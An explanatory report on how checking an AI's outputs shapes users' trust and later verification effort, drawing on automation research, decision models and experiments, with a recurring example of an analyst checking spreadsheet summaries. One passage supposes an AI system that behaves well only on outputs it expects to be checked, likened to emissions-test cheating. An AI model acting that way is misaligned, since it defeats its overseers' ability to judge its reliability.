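# How verifying AI outputs affects user trust and later verification effort

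## What it means to verify, trust and rely on an AI system

People who use an AI system at work usually check some of its output before they act on it. What they find affects how much they trust the system and may affect how closely they check its later output. Psychologists and engineers first studied this with autopilots and automatic controllers in industrial plants. The same question now applies to chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user).

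An analyst at a retail chain might use an AI assistant to summarize the sales spreadsheet that each branch sends her, giving the month's total, the change since last month and the product line that moved most. For the first fifty summaries, she opens the spreadsheet, adds up the sales column herself and looks up the product line, and she finds no errors. After that, she skims each summary, thinks the total looks about right and sends it to her manager. Some weeks later, the assistant leaves a branch's online orders out of a total, and the wrong figure goes into the company's accounts.

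### Three links in the worry

The worry about this analyst combines three claims that are easy to conflate: successful checks raise trust, trust reduces later checking, and reduced checking lets errors through. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a paper on how regulators should treat false output from generative AI, describes them as a single process in which rising accuracy leads users to generalise from a system's average performance to each answer, take answers at face value and verify less. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) raised a similar concern that a model's false statements can become more dangerous as the model becomes more truthful, because users build up trust by asking about things they already know, then carry that trust over to subjects where they could not spot a mistake.

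Any of the three claims can fail while the others hold. Fifty checks that find no errors might teach the analyst only that the assistant handles tidy spreadsheets from large branches well. Or she might trust it no more than before and skim because the month is ending. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the reasons other than trust that people rely on a system. Skimming a correct summary does no harm, so the damage depends on how many errors remain and whether a full check would have found them.

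Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. A survey might find that users who trust a system check it little, but it would not show which came first, because people who stopped checking for lack of time may well describe the system as trustworthy afterwards. The claim that trust reduces checking looks least secure for ordinary chatbot use. According to *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), none of the earlier research it discusses tests that claim directly in open-ended, everyday conversations. In the classic studies, a person accepted or overrode a single recommendation, often with no way to verify it at the time. A chatbot user can quickly rephrase the question, regenerate the answer or look the fact up elsewhere. Checking may then be a routine that continues regardless of trust, and the analyst might still be adding up columns at summary three hundred out of habit.

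She may be right to skim, because checking less can be sensible once the system has a long enough record of low-stakes work without errors.

### Origins in research on automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that engineers automate the normal running of a process plant because the controller does the job better than a person, then leave a person to check that it works and take over when it does not. She thought the monitoring was nearly impossible, because vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot sustain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She wrote that operators will also monitor poorly when the automatic equipment has worked acceptably for a long time. Managers could make operators keep a log, but this would not ensure that they paid attention, because "people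 can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

Bainbridge bases her argument on other people's studies. She expected that when a computer weighs more factors than a person can follow, and weighs them faster, the person would judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable. The analyst does roughly this in deciding that "the total looks about right". Her paper also complicates the three-link account, because attention to an uneventful display fades whether or not the operator trusts the machine. A good record could therefore reduce checking directly, through boredom, rather than by increasing trust.

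John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, made trust central to the field. It describes failures caused by both too much and too little trust. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so risked losing the benefits of automation. The review recommends trust that matches what the automation can do, which may mean increasing trust or reducing it.

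### Kinds of checking

*Verification* is anything a user does to test whether an AI output is correct before relying on it. An *outcome check* evaluates the final output against the facts, a test or an independent source, as when the analyst adds up the column. *Process inspection* means reading the AI's stated reasoning, plan or steps. Many current models produce a *reasoning trace*, which is step-by-step text that comes before or alongside the answer. The analyst could read the trace to see which columns it lists as added together.

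The two kinds of check roughly match two of the grounds for trust in Lee and See's account: performance (what the automation does) and process (how it works). People infer one from the other. Fifty correct totals could persuade the analyst that the assistant has a sound method for reading spreadsheets, although she has never looked at it. A sensible-looking method can also persuade a reader that the final number is right.

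*Partial verification* covers only some outputs, some steps or some kinds of error. Nearly all checking is partial, even when it feels thorough. A clean record is evidence only about the kinds of error the check could have found. The analyst checked all of the first fifty summaries, but she tested each total by adding up the same column the assistant had used. If a branch had entered returned goods in that column as sales, her sum would have repeated the assistant's mistake and the summary would have passed.

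If the assistant is an agent that edits the company's workbook itself, it may also stop and ask the analyst to allow its next action, a request known as an *approval prompt*. Clicking "yes" is verification only if she has looked at the proposed change. Otherwise, she is like the operators Bainbridge described, who could fill in a log without noticing the numbers they wrote.

### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

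*Trust* is the user's attitude that the system will do the task well when the user is exposed to the consequences, a definition close to Lee and See's. The analyst trusts the assistant if she expects the next total to be right, knowing that her own name goes on the report. *Reliance* is what she does, in this case sending the summary on. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. Beliefs about the system shape the user's trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and the user acts on that intention only if time, effort and circumstances allow.

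People can even rely more on a source they trust less. In the interviews and think-aloud sessions of *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, because it was available at any hour and nobody was watching. One remark about the AI was "It's terrible at math", and another was "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Interviews like these provide little evidence of how common this pattern is, but because it does occur, trust cannot be inferred from use.

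*Calibrated trust* matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Trust can be right on average but wrong for particular tasks. Suppose an assistant gets 99 percent of standard spreadsheets right and 80 percent of those with an unusual layout. An analyst who expects 95 percent from both may be about right overall but will check the standard ones too much and the unusual ones too little. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, likewise emphasises whether users recognise when a system is more or less reliable and adapt accordingly.

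Calibration also requires a right answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers have applied the idea to decisions that have no right answer or where people work out their goals as they go. The objection seems right, and it limits what this report can cover. If the manager asks the assistant what the chain should do about falling sales, the analyst can verify the figures in the reply, but there may be no fact to check the advice against.

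*Over-reliance* means acting on wrong outputs, or checking less than the system's error rate and the stakes warrant. Not all researchers include both parts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, counts users as over-relying when they accept incorrect advice. When Ibrahim and colleagues sorted reports of AI incidents, they looked for people who had relied on a system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. The difference matters because outcomes depend partly on luck. An analyst who sends two hundred unread summaries to the accounts department, all of them correct, has accepted no incorrect advice but may have taken an unjustifiable risk. Another analyst may check as much as the stakes justify and still pass on an error.

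*Complacency* is checking or monitoring an automated system less than a stated standard requires. If the firm's rule is to open one spreadsheet in ten and the analyst opens none, she is complacent. Without some such standard the word is just a reproach. *Automation bias* concerns how people weigh information. It is the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over other available information, as when a branch manager writes that sales fell, the summary reports a rise, and the analyst goes with the summary. (The EU's AI Act uses the term more loosely. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page describes a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, which would take in most of this section's vocabulary.)

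A *commission error* is following a wrong automated recommendation. The analyst makes one if she reorders a product that is not selling because the summary recommended it. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the automated aid failed to flag it.

### Why the measures disagree

Researchers use at least five measures of whether trust has risen or checking has fallen, and these can move in different directions for the same person.

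Questionnaires measure self-reported trust with items such as "I can depend on this system". They record only the user's attitude. Raees and Papangelis conclude that such ratings do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on a system appropriately. Lee and See report an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about their tendency towards complacency detected more of the automation's failures than low scorers did (53.4 percent versus 18.7 percent) when its reliability stayed constant.

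Agreement is the share of the system's answers that the user accepts, whether or not they are right. When the system is reliable, agreement changes little with how carefully the user checks. Suppose 4 of the analyst's next 200 summaries contain an error. She would accept 98 percent of the 200 if she found all four errors and 100 percent if she read nothing.

Agreement also includes cases where people reached the system's answer independently. To separate these from cases where people followed the system, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people decide first, then see the AI's advice, then revise if they wished. This solves the problem but makes the task less realistic, at least for studying verification. An analyst who has already written her own summary has done the work that skimming would have saved her, so this design can measure whether she defers to the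 assistant but can't show much about whether she would have opened the spreadsheet.

Benk and Sokol point out that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, often by how frequently users agree with the AI. A study that uses the same measure for both cannot show that one leads to the other.

Two measures track checking more directly. The first is the share of the needed information that a person opened. For the analyst, this would be the share of the spreadsheets behind the summaries. It gives an upper limit on how much she checked against the spreadsheets, because she may open a file and barely look at it. The second is time per item, which is easier to collect but harder to interpret. A fall from four minutes to one could mean that the analyst has started to skim, or that she has become quicker at finding the right column.

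The *catch rate* is the share of actual errors that a check detects, and it is the measure most directly related to whether errors get through. The expected number of missed errors is the number of outputs, times the error rate, times one minus the catch rate. Suppose the analyst fully checks a random quarter of 200 summaries and never misses an error in those she checks. Her expected catch rate is 25 percent. About three errors reach her manager if the error rate is 2 percent, and about fifteen if it is 10 percent, even though her checking is the same. Measuring the catch rate requires knowing where the errors are. Experimenters can plant errors, but a company's own records seldom include mistakes that nobody noticed. Good systems also make few errors, and a catch rate calculated from only four could easily have been very different by chance.

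The three links describe how one person changes over time, so researchers have to measure each person more than once, whichever measure they use. Raees and Papangelis found that most of the experiments scored reliance separately for each interaction and that few tracked how it develops. Twenty of the 22 also used novices, mainly lay people or paid online participants, who have less to lose from an error than an analyst whose name is on the report.

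## When a run of successful checks justifies checking less

A check is worth making when its expected benefit exceeds its cost. The expected benefit is the product of three numbers: the probability that the output is wrong, the catch rate of the check, and the loss if an error gets through. The analyst should therefore check a summary when

error probability × catch rate × loss > cost of checking

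Suppose a wrong total takes the accounts department 200 minutes longer to fix than it would take the analyst, and a check takes her 5 minutes. If the assistant gets one summary in ten wrong and she catches every error, each check saves 20 minutes on average, so she should check. If it gets one in a hundred wrong, each check saves only 2 minutes, so she should send the summary on unread. The break-even error rate is 2.5 percent. An analyst who trusts the assistant more expects fewer errors and so checks less, which is a mistake only if her estimate of the error rate is too low.

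If all the summaries carry the same risk and take equally long to check, then under the rule she should check all of them or none. Checking only some makes sense when the risks differ, or when she can vary how hard she looks. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, an analysis of how much time AI assistance saves, models checking as a search in which each further minute is less likely to turn up the error. In one worked example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair and 600 minutes to undo if it gets out, so checking saves time only if the error rate is above about 0.85 percent. A worker who underestimates the error rate tenfold can save about 12 minutes of work per task, but total time rises by 33.5 minutes once someone has dealt with the extra errors. Overestimating it tenfold wastes only about 7 minutes. The exact figures depend on the assumed search curve,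 but they are a reason to assume a higher error rate when unsure.

Lijo also tested the model on an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs at a stated price per lookup. When told that 3 percent of the drafts were wrong, though the true rate was 30 percent, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews and left a wrong figure in 22.5 percent of the briefs. When told the true rate, it left no wrong figures. It corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it. The experiment used one language model with the costs written into its prompt, so it illustrates what the rule implies but is not evidence about people.

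The answer also depends on whose loss the rule counts. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result, and an employer who values success and effort differently. In the model, some rational workers who know how accurate the AI is still check less than the employer would like. Suppose a wrong total means only 20 minutes of apologies for the analyst. If one total in ten is wrong, a 5-minute check saves the company 20 minutes on average but saves her only 2, so she skips it even if she doesn't trust the AI too much. Huang and colleagues also find that a tiny difference in skill at spotting errors can separate a worker who verifies from one who does not verify at all.

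The burden of a check also varies, because five minutes are harder to spare at the end of the month than at the start. *PA-User* (2026), a simulation of people reading AI-generated content, represents this with an effort budget that each check reduces. Its simulated reader can accept, verify or discard an item, depending on trust, stakes and remaining effort. The simple rule leaves out discarding, but an analyst who thinks a summary is probably wrong may do better to write her own.

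### Can sensible monitoring still miss failures?

In 2000 the human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki applied similar reasoning to people who monitor automation. An operator with several displays can look at only one at a time, so the best strategy is to look at each as often as the frequency and seriousness of its failures warrant. For a very reliable display, that may be seldom. Even an operator who follows this strategy perfectly will miss some failures because they begin and end between looks. Moray and Inagaki concluded that a missed failure does not prove complacency. To prove it, an experimenter would have to work out how often the operator should have looked and show that she looked less often than that.

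They also thought the word "complacency" was unfair. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance on how accident investigators use the term, quotes their view that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". On this argument, the wrong total in the company's accounts does not show that the analyst was wrong to start skimming, because she might have been following the best available policy and had bad luck.

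Raja Parasuraman, whose experiments had helped establish the idea of complacency, replied in a 2010 review with Dietrich Manzey. They agreed that complacency has to be judged against a standard, and said it should also have an observable effect on system performance. But they kept the concept, because an experimenter can set a standard without calculating how often an operator should ideally check, for instance by counting how many of the needed readings the operator opens. This seems a good answer to the charge that complacency can't be measured. It doesn't settle whether the operator was being unreasonable, because if the standard is to open every reading, a sensible shortcut counts as complacency.

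In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson tried to calculate how often people should check an automatic system. They used eye-movement data from 24 people who flew a simulated aircraft while the system corrected most of the malfunctions on four engine gauges. Of the 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute block, the reliable version left 2 for the person to catch and the unreliable version left 7. According to the model, people should glance at the gauges about every 4.3 seconds with either version. Those whose automation was always reliable looked less often than the other groups, and their monitoring was worse than the optimum by the model's measure. It deteriorated over the first three blocks, then improved, and was comparable to the other groups' by the eighth. Bagheri and Jamieson took this as evidence against complacency,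 since complacency should grow with experience.

The finding that both versions deserve equal attention follows largely from how the model scores missed failures. It uses the percentage missed, so missing half of two failures is as bad as missing half of seven. If each missed failure adds its own harm, as in the decision rule, a gauge with two failures should be checked less often than one with seven. Moray and Inagaki's general point still holds, but the "optimal" rate of checking depends on a prior choice about how to measure the harm of an error.

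### What fifty clean checks establish

The analyst does not know the assistant's error rate, and her fifty clean checks are her evidence about it. Suppose first that her checks miss nothing. If the error rate is p, the chance of fifty clean summaries in a row is (1 − p)^50, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 5.8 percent. At any higher rate, she would have found an error more than 95 percent of the time, so 5.8 percent is the upper bound at 95 percent confidence. (Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives nearly the same answer.)

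Now suppose that she notices only 40 percent of the errors in the outputs she checks. The probability that a check finds an error is then 0.4 × p, where p is the error rate. The fifty clean checks limit that probability to 5.8 percent, so the error rate could be as high as 14.5 percent.

These bounds are cautious, but the decision rule needs a best estimate. A common method starts from a uniform prior, which treats every error rate from zero to 100 percent as equally likely before any checks. If the checks catch every error, the average estimate after n clean checks is 1 ÷ (n + 2). For the analyst's 50 clean checks, that is 1 in 52, or about 1.9 percent. If her checks catch only 40 percent of errors, 1.9 percent is the estimated chance that her next check finds an error, and dividing by 0.4 gives an estimated error rate of about 4.8 percent.

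| After fifty clean checks | Her checks catch every error | Her checks catch 40 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on the error rate (95 percent confidence) | 5.8 percent | 14.5 percent |
| Average estimate of the error rate | 1.9 percent | 4.8 percent |
| Expected saving from another check of the same kind | 3.8 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
| Expected saving from a check that catches everything | 3.8 minutes | 9.6 minutes |

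If each uncaught error wastes 200 minutes, another check of the same kind after fifty clean ones saves the analyst 3.8 minutes on average, whether such checks catch every error or miss many. Her clean record lets her estimate how many errors more checks of the same kind would catch, but not how many errors exist. If her quick check takes 5 minutes and catches 40 percent of errors, she is right to stop making it. A thorough check that catches every error would still be worth making, because it would take 8 minutes and save 9.6 on average. Her fifty clean quick checks therefore justify replacing the quick check with the thorough one. If all fifty had been thorough, neither kind would be worth making now.

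She would have to know her catch rate to tell these situations apart, and she can't learn it from a run of clean checks. Experimenters who plant flaws in a model's reasoning can measure how many of them readers catch, but an analyst usually has to guess. An average catch rate of 40 percent may also hide differences between kinds of error. If she catches every arithmetic mistake but never notices returned goods entered as sales, her fifty clean checks put an upper bound of 5.8 percent on the rate of arithmetic mistakes and no bound on the rate of miscounted returns. The 14.5 percent bound applies only if she knows that arithmetic mistakes make up 40 percent of all errors. To find out, she would have to check some summaries in a different way, for example by phoning the branch.

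Whether fifty is enough also depends on how sure she wants to be. With a 5-minute check and a 200-minute loss, she could stop after 39 clean checks if she went by the average estimate. To be 95 percent confident that another check of the same kind isn't worth it, she needs 119. The number rises quickly with the stakes, and at Lijo's break-even rate of 0.85 percent, it takes 352 clean drafts of the same kind of task. In the AI reviewer experiment, where the break-even rate was 4.5 percent, about 67 would have been enough. The model that wrote the drafts made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, so Lijo concludes that the review could have been skipped at those stakes, but only because someone had counted the errors.

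People seldom start from a uniform prior, because they have usually heard something about the aid from a vendor, a colleague or the news. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes that a person's sense of an aid's reliability is a weighted average of what they were told and the share of observed verdicts that were right. If the analyst heard that the assistant gets 10 percent of summaries wrong, and she gives that warning the weight of 20 observed summaries, then fifty clean ones lower her estimate to just under 3 percent. This is reasonable only if her checks could have found the errors she was warned about; otherwise, she is discarding a good warning because of bad evidence.

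### Checking part of a chain

Suppose the assistant now works as an agent and takes 20 steps to produce the quarterly report, each with an independent 2 percent chance of error. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 percent. If the analyst inspects five steps and finds them all sound, the chance of an error among the other fifteen is still 1 − 0.98^15, or about 26 percent.

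If she did not already know the 2 percent error rate, she would learn very little about it from five clean steps, since the 95 percent upper bound after five clean checks is about 45 percent. She could still mistake those five steps for enough evidence that the whole is sound.

The figure changes if she checks the steps most likely to contain errors. Five of the twenty, perhaps those that merge files from different branches, might each have a 6 percent chance of error, while the other fifteen have about 0.67 percent each, which keeps the average at 2 percent. If she checks the five risky steps and corrects the errors she finds, the chance of at least one error in the other fifteen falls to just under 10 percent.

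Errors in a chain may also share a cause. If the assistant misreads the date format at the start, every later step may be wrong. In the extreme case where all twenty steps fail together or not at all, a thorough check of any one step shows whether the rest are right. Real chains presumably fall between this case and one where errors are independent. Checking the final figure can catch a mistake from any step, if the user has an independent way of knowing what the figure should be.

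### When the record stops applying

This arithmetic assumes that the outputs the analyst has checked resemble those she is about to trust. That assumption can fail if she checks only the easy ones. Suppose nine spreadsheets in ten have the standard layout, and the assistant gets 1 percent of those wrong and 20 percent of the rest. Its overall error rate is 2.9 percent, which is above the 2.5 percent break-even point. If she checks fifty standard spreadsheets because they are quick to check, she has about a 60 percent chance of finding no errors. If she chose fifty at random, the chance would be 23 percent.

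A model update creates a similar problem, because the fifty clean summaries came from a system that the vendor has since replaced. They are still useful evidence if the new version resembles the old one, but the analyst may not know whether it does, or even that there has been an update. Expected changes also affect which tests are worth running. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) let language models pay to test either of two collaborators, one of which might later be replaced. Testing neither was the best choice in 32 of 74 scenarios, yet most of the models paid for tests anyway. Of 108 unnecessary tests, 107 were of the collaborator that would stay the same. The results would have remained relevant, but were not worth the cost of the test. People may not test the way these models did, but for them too, a test done for information is useful only if its result could change a later decision.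 Checks just after an update are therefore likely to be more useful than further checks on a familiar version.

New types of task are harder to spot than updates, because an unfamiliar task may look like a familiar one. Lijo reworks the results of an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task that resembled their ordinary work but that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and got it right 84.5 percent of the time. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes and got it right 70.6 percent of the time. A third group, who also had an overview of how to prompt the model, took 26.2 minutes and got it right 60 percent of the time. Good experiences elsewhere may have made the consultants who used GPT-4 too trusting, or they may have checked little because they had little to lose from a wrong answer. Lijo points out that the published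 data cannot separate the two explanations.

A clean record is the weakest evidence against rare but serious errors. If one summary in 200 contains a mistake that leads to 10,000 minutes of lost time, perhaps through a wrong tax filing, the expected loss is 50 minutes per summary. Yet the analyst has a 78 percent chance of checking fifty summaries without finding such a mistake. Urs Gruber describes the same problem in the training of ski guides. A slope with a 1 in 20 chance of an avalanche is far too dangerous by the guides' own rules, but on average a skier can go down it 19 times without harm. Each safe run may weaken the skier's faith in the rules, and nobody finds out how close the slope came to an avalanche.

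The inference fails if a system behaves differently when someone is testing it. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software recognised the test conditions. An AI system that could tell which outputs its user would check might have a perfect record on those alone. This could happen without any intent, because a system tuned on the outputs people inspect could become better at those than at others. The analyst can partly protect herself by choosing at random which summaries to check, after the assistant has produced them.

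A system that is accurate at first can also mislead users later. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss five reasoning questions with a language model and then revise their answers. In one condition, the model argued for the correct answer in the first four conversations, and the students learned after each one that it had been right. For 24 of these students, the model then argued for a wrong answer in the fifth, and it still persuaded them at well above the rate expected by chance. Four conversations are a short record, but the students had no way of knowing that the fifth would be different.

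### How a user who stops checking stops learning

Each summary the analyst checks gives her some evidence about the assistant's reliability. Once she stops checking, her estimate of its reliability doesn't change unless someone else finds a mistake and tells her. Researchers call this *selective feedback*, meaning that a person's own decisions determine which outcomes she sees.

Its effects are lopsided. An analyst who trusts the assistant too little goes on checking, sees that the totals are right and revises her view. An analyst who trusts it too much stops checking and sees nothing that could correct her. Suppose the assistant is wrong 5 percent of the time, her 5-minute checks miss nothing, and she follows the rule above, stopping after 39 clean checks in a row. A check is really worth 10 minutes, so she ought to continue. But there is a 13.5 percent chance that her first 39 summaries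 are all correct. About one analyst in seven would therefore stop too early through bad luck alone, having reasoned correctly from what she saw, and would then have no evidence to make her start again. (Someone who distrusts the assistant so much that she discards its summaries unread also learns nothing, so extreme distrust can persist in the same way.)

Jones and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of what happens without feedback. They gave students hard two-option questions (average accuracy in a preliminary test was 47 percent) and told them not to look anything up. The model was always right or always wrong in its early conversations, and some students saw the correct answer after each conversation. With that feedback, students followed the consistently right model 67 percent of the time and the consistently wrong one 21 percent of the time. Without it, they followed the right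 model 38 percent of the time and the wrong one 48 percent. The model's track record made no reliable difference in that group, and talking to the model at length did not help students tell which kind they had.

The participants were undergraduates answering puzzles with little at stake, and they had no choice about checking, whereas the analyst can open the spreadsheet whenever she likes. But once she stops opening it, she is in much the same position as the students who got no feedback. Students tended to rely heavily on the model from the start, and they relied on it less after seeing it make mistakes. Good results mostly kept their trust high instead of raising it, which complicates the idea that successful checks raise trust. Testing whether people check less as an automated aid proves reliable requires experiments in which they can check its output.

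Users who stop checking may also get worse at it. *Verification Learning Theory* proposes that each check, whatever prompted it, strengthens the user's grasp of the rule needed to judge that kind of claim, while reading an explanation without checking adds only a small fraction as much. If that is right, an analyst who returns to the spreadsheets after a year of skimming will catch a smaller share of errors than when she stopped, so finding none will be weaker evidence that the output is correct.

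A few random checks still provide some evidence of the assistant's accuracy, even when no single check is worth the time under the decision rule. Suppose the analyst checks one summary in ten, chosen at random, which takes her an average of half a minute per summary. An update then raises the assistant's error rate to 10 percent. If she catches every error in the summaries she checks, she will find the first one after about 100 summaries on average, by which time about nine wrong totals will have gone out. Checking one in four would cut that to about three, but would take an average of a minute and a quarter per summary.

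## Experiments on checking after experience with an automated aid

Long before chatbots, psychologists tested whether people check an automated aid less as it proves reliable. Participants ran a simulated aircraft or spacecraft with automation that was usually right, and they could check it at any time. The researchers recorded what happened when the automation failed.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine detected only some of them, and the person was supposed to catch the rest. For some people, the routine's detection rate stayed either high or low throughout. For the others, it switched between high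 and low every ten minutes. People whose routine had a constant detection rate caught 33 percent of the malfunctions it missed, while people whose routine had a changing rate caught 82 percent. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

Everyone in the unchanging group had an aid that performed steadily, but some of those aids were consistently poor, so the results don't prove that a good record makes people careless. On this evidence, an analyst whose assistant makes no errors one month and several the next might keep checking spreadsheets for longer than one whose assistant makes a few errors every month.

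Competing work also mattered. People who only had to monitor caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. The 33 percent figure probably arose because people with three tasks took their attention away from the one that seemed to need it least. Bainbridge's explanation, that attention to an uneventful display fades by itself, doesn't seem to explain the figure, although the 30-minute sessions were barely long enough for the fading she described.

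Parasuraman and colleagues measured how many failures people caught. A low score could mean that people seldom looked at the relevant display, or that they looked but missed the failure. Telling these apart requires a record of what each person looked at.

### Recording what people open

Dietrich Manzey and several colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran experiments with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a version with five subsystems, which control oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. When something breaks, an alarm comes on and an automated aid displays a diagnosis, such as a blocked valve or a faulty sensor. The operator must then send a repair order. A repair takes 60 seconds, and if the order was wrong, the warning light stays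 red. Meanwhile, the operator must record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute.

To see the readings that would confirm or contradict the diagnosis, the operator has to click on a tank, a flow meter or a graph, which then shows its data for ten seconds. Each kind of fault has its own symptoms, so the experimenters could list in advance the checks needed to be sure of the diagnosis. The simplest faults need two readings and harder ones need three or four. The hardest need two readings and two trial adjustments to the system, because two different faults produce the same readings at first.

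The measure of checking is the share of necessary readings that the operator opens before sending the repair order. Someone who opens three of four scores 75 percent. This is an outcome check, because the readings come from the life-support system and not from the aid. The log also shows which readings the operator skipped, which a count of caught failures would not show.

### Being warned and seeing a failure

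*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes an earlier experiment by the Berlin group that compared two ways of preparing people for the aid's mistakes. The experimenters told one group that the aid might fail. The other group also saw it give false diagnoses during training. In the later test, those who had seen false diagnoses checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned. About 21 percent of the participants still followed a wrong diagnosis. When the aid displayed no fault, having seen false diagnoses made no difference to how much people checked.

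That last result was exploratory, so in 2008 Bahner and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which the aid raises no alarm. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who ignored the instructions. The experimenter told everyone that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training. After each 20-minute unit, the experimenter gave this half feedback on their own fault detection so that they would notice the aid's misses. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

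While no alarm was showing, people who had seen missed alarms in training opened about 19 readings a minute, and people who had only heard the warning opened about 14. When the aid missed its first fault in the test, 80 percent of the warning-only group failed to notice before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18 percent of those who had seen missed alarms. By the second missed fault, the figures were 22 and 18 percent. Experiencing one failure during the test had apparently brought the warning-only group's detection close to the other group's, which the warning had not done.

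Seeing missed alarms taught participants that an alarm might fail to sound, but it did not improve how they checked the diagnosis when one did. Both groups opened about 60 percent of the relevant readings, and 74 percent of all participants followed the false diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups.

If the analyst is like these students, finding a wrong total will lead her to check totals more closely but not the product line that moved most. That is sensible if the assistant calculates the two separately, but if a misread file can spoil both, she should be suspicious of both. It is also unclear how general the pattern is. Bahner and colleagues point out that distrust spread from one function of a system to another in a 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray.

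In the same experiment, people who later rejected the false diagnosis had opened 89 percent of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, when the aid was working, compared with 49 percent for people who accepted it. Those who rejected it may simply have been more conscientious or better at the task. Neither group's checking changed significantly over those nine faults, so there was no clear sign that a growing record of success reduced checking.

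### Two feedback loops

Manzey and colleagues proposed that an aid's successes and failures affect checking through two opposing loops. In the success loop, each correct recommendation raises the user's trust, and the user checks less. Because the aid is reliable, the user saves effort with no visible harm, and so checks even less. They compared this to *learned carelessness*, a habit of skipping precautions that grows because skipping them has had no bad consequences so far. In the failure loop, an error that the user notices lowers trust and increases checking. Manzey and colleagues expected failure to have a much stronger effect than success.

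The analyst might skip checking the first few spreadsheets because of her trust. In the success loop, she would then learn to skip the rest after some uneventful weeks. She could keep skipping checks even if her trust stopped rising.

Their first experiment gives only limited support to the idea that success reduces checking. Of 56 engineering students, 42 worked with an aid for three blocks of 40 minutes, in which it correctly diagnosed 18 faults in a row. Over that time, they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential. They went on opening about 93.5 percent of the necessary ones, with no significant decline. A supervisor who simply counted clicks would have concluded that checking was slipping, when in fact people had learned which readings they needed. (This is one way in which reduced checking can be justified.)

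People checked somewhat less thoroughly when checking took more effort, completing 97.6 percent of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1 percent for the hardest. The shortfall was greatest among those with the most automated of three versions of the aid, which carried out the whole repair as soon as the operator confirmed the diagnosis. For the hardest faults, most of them looked at the necessary readings but tended to skip the trial adjustments. They also confirmed diagnoses sooner than people who had to do the repair themselves.

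In an earlier experiment with almost the same task, Lorenz and colleagues found that people with the most automated aid spent more time checking. Manzey and colleagues point to the design of Lorenz's aid, which waited for a fixed period in case the operator wanted to veto the repair, so deciding quickly gained the operator nothing. Differences in time pressure and practice make the comparison uncertain, but it suggests that an aid discourages checking when quick approval gets the work done sooner.

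The second experiment tested the two loops more directly. According to *Misuse of automation*, an earlier report of the same study by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, the 88 engineering students first practised finding faults without the aid for about four hours and passed a 45-minute test. The experimenters told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always cross-check its diagnoses. They then divided the students into four groups of 22. Every group's session ended with a wrong diagnosis, but the groups differed in what the aid had done before it. The experimenters told everyone to expect five 30-minute blocks, so that nobody could tell when the session was about to end.

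| The aid's record before the final wrong diagnosis | People who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 5 correct diagnoses | 6 of 22 |
| 20 correct diagnoses | 3 of 22 |
| 1 wrong diagnosis, then 5 correct | 0 of 22 |
| 1 wrong diagnosis, then 20 correct | 2 of 22 |

Trust changed much as the theory predicted. The experimenters measured it in the two groups that saw 20 correct diagnoses, using a ten-point rating hidden among questions about other parts of the system. Among people whose aid had not yet failed, trust rose over the first three blocks, then fell to slightly below its starting level after the wrong diagnosis at the end. Among people whose aid failed at the start, trust dropped sharply and immediately. Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for that one failure, and this group's ratings never reached the other group's.

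People who had seen an early failure opened 97.4 percent of the necessary readings, and people who had not seen one opened 92 percent. This gap lasted for the whole session. Trust recovered in the first group and rose in the second, but checking did not change significantly across the four blocks in either group.

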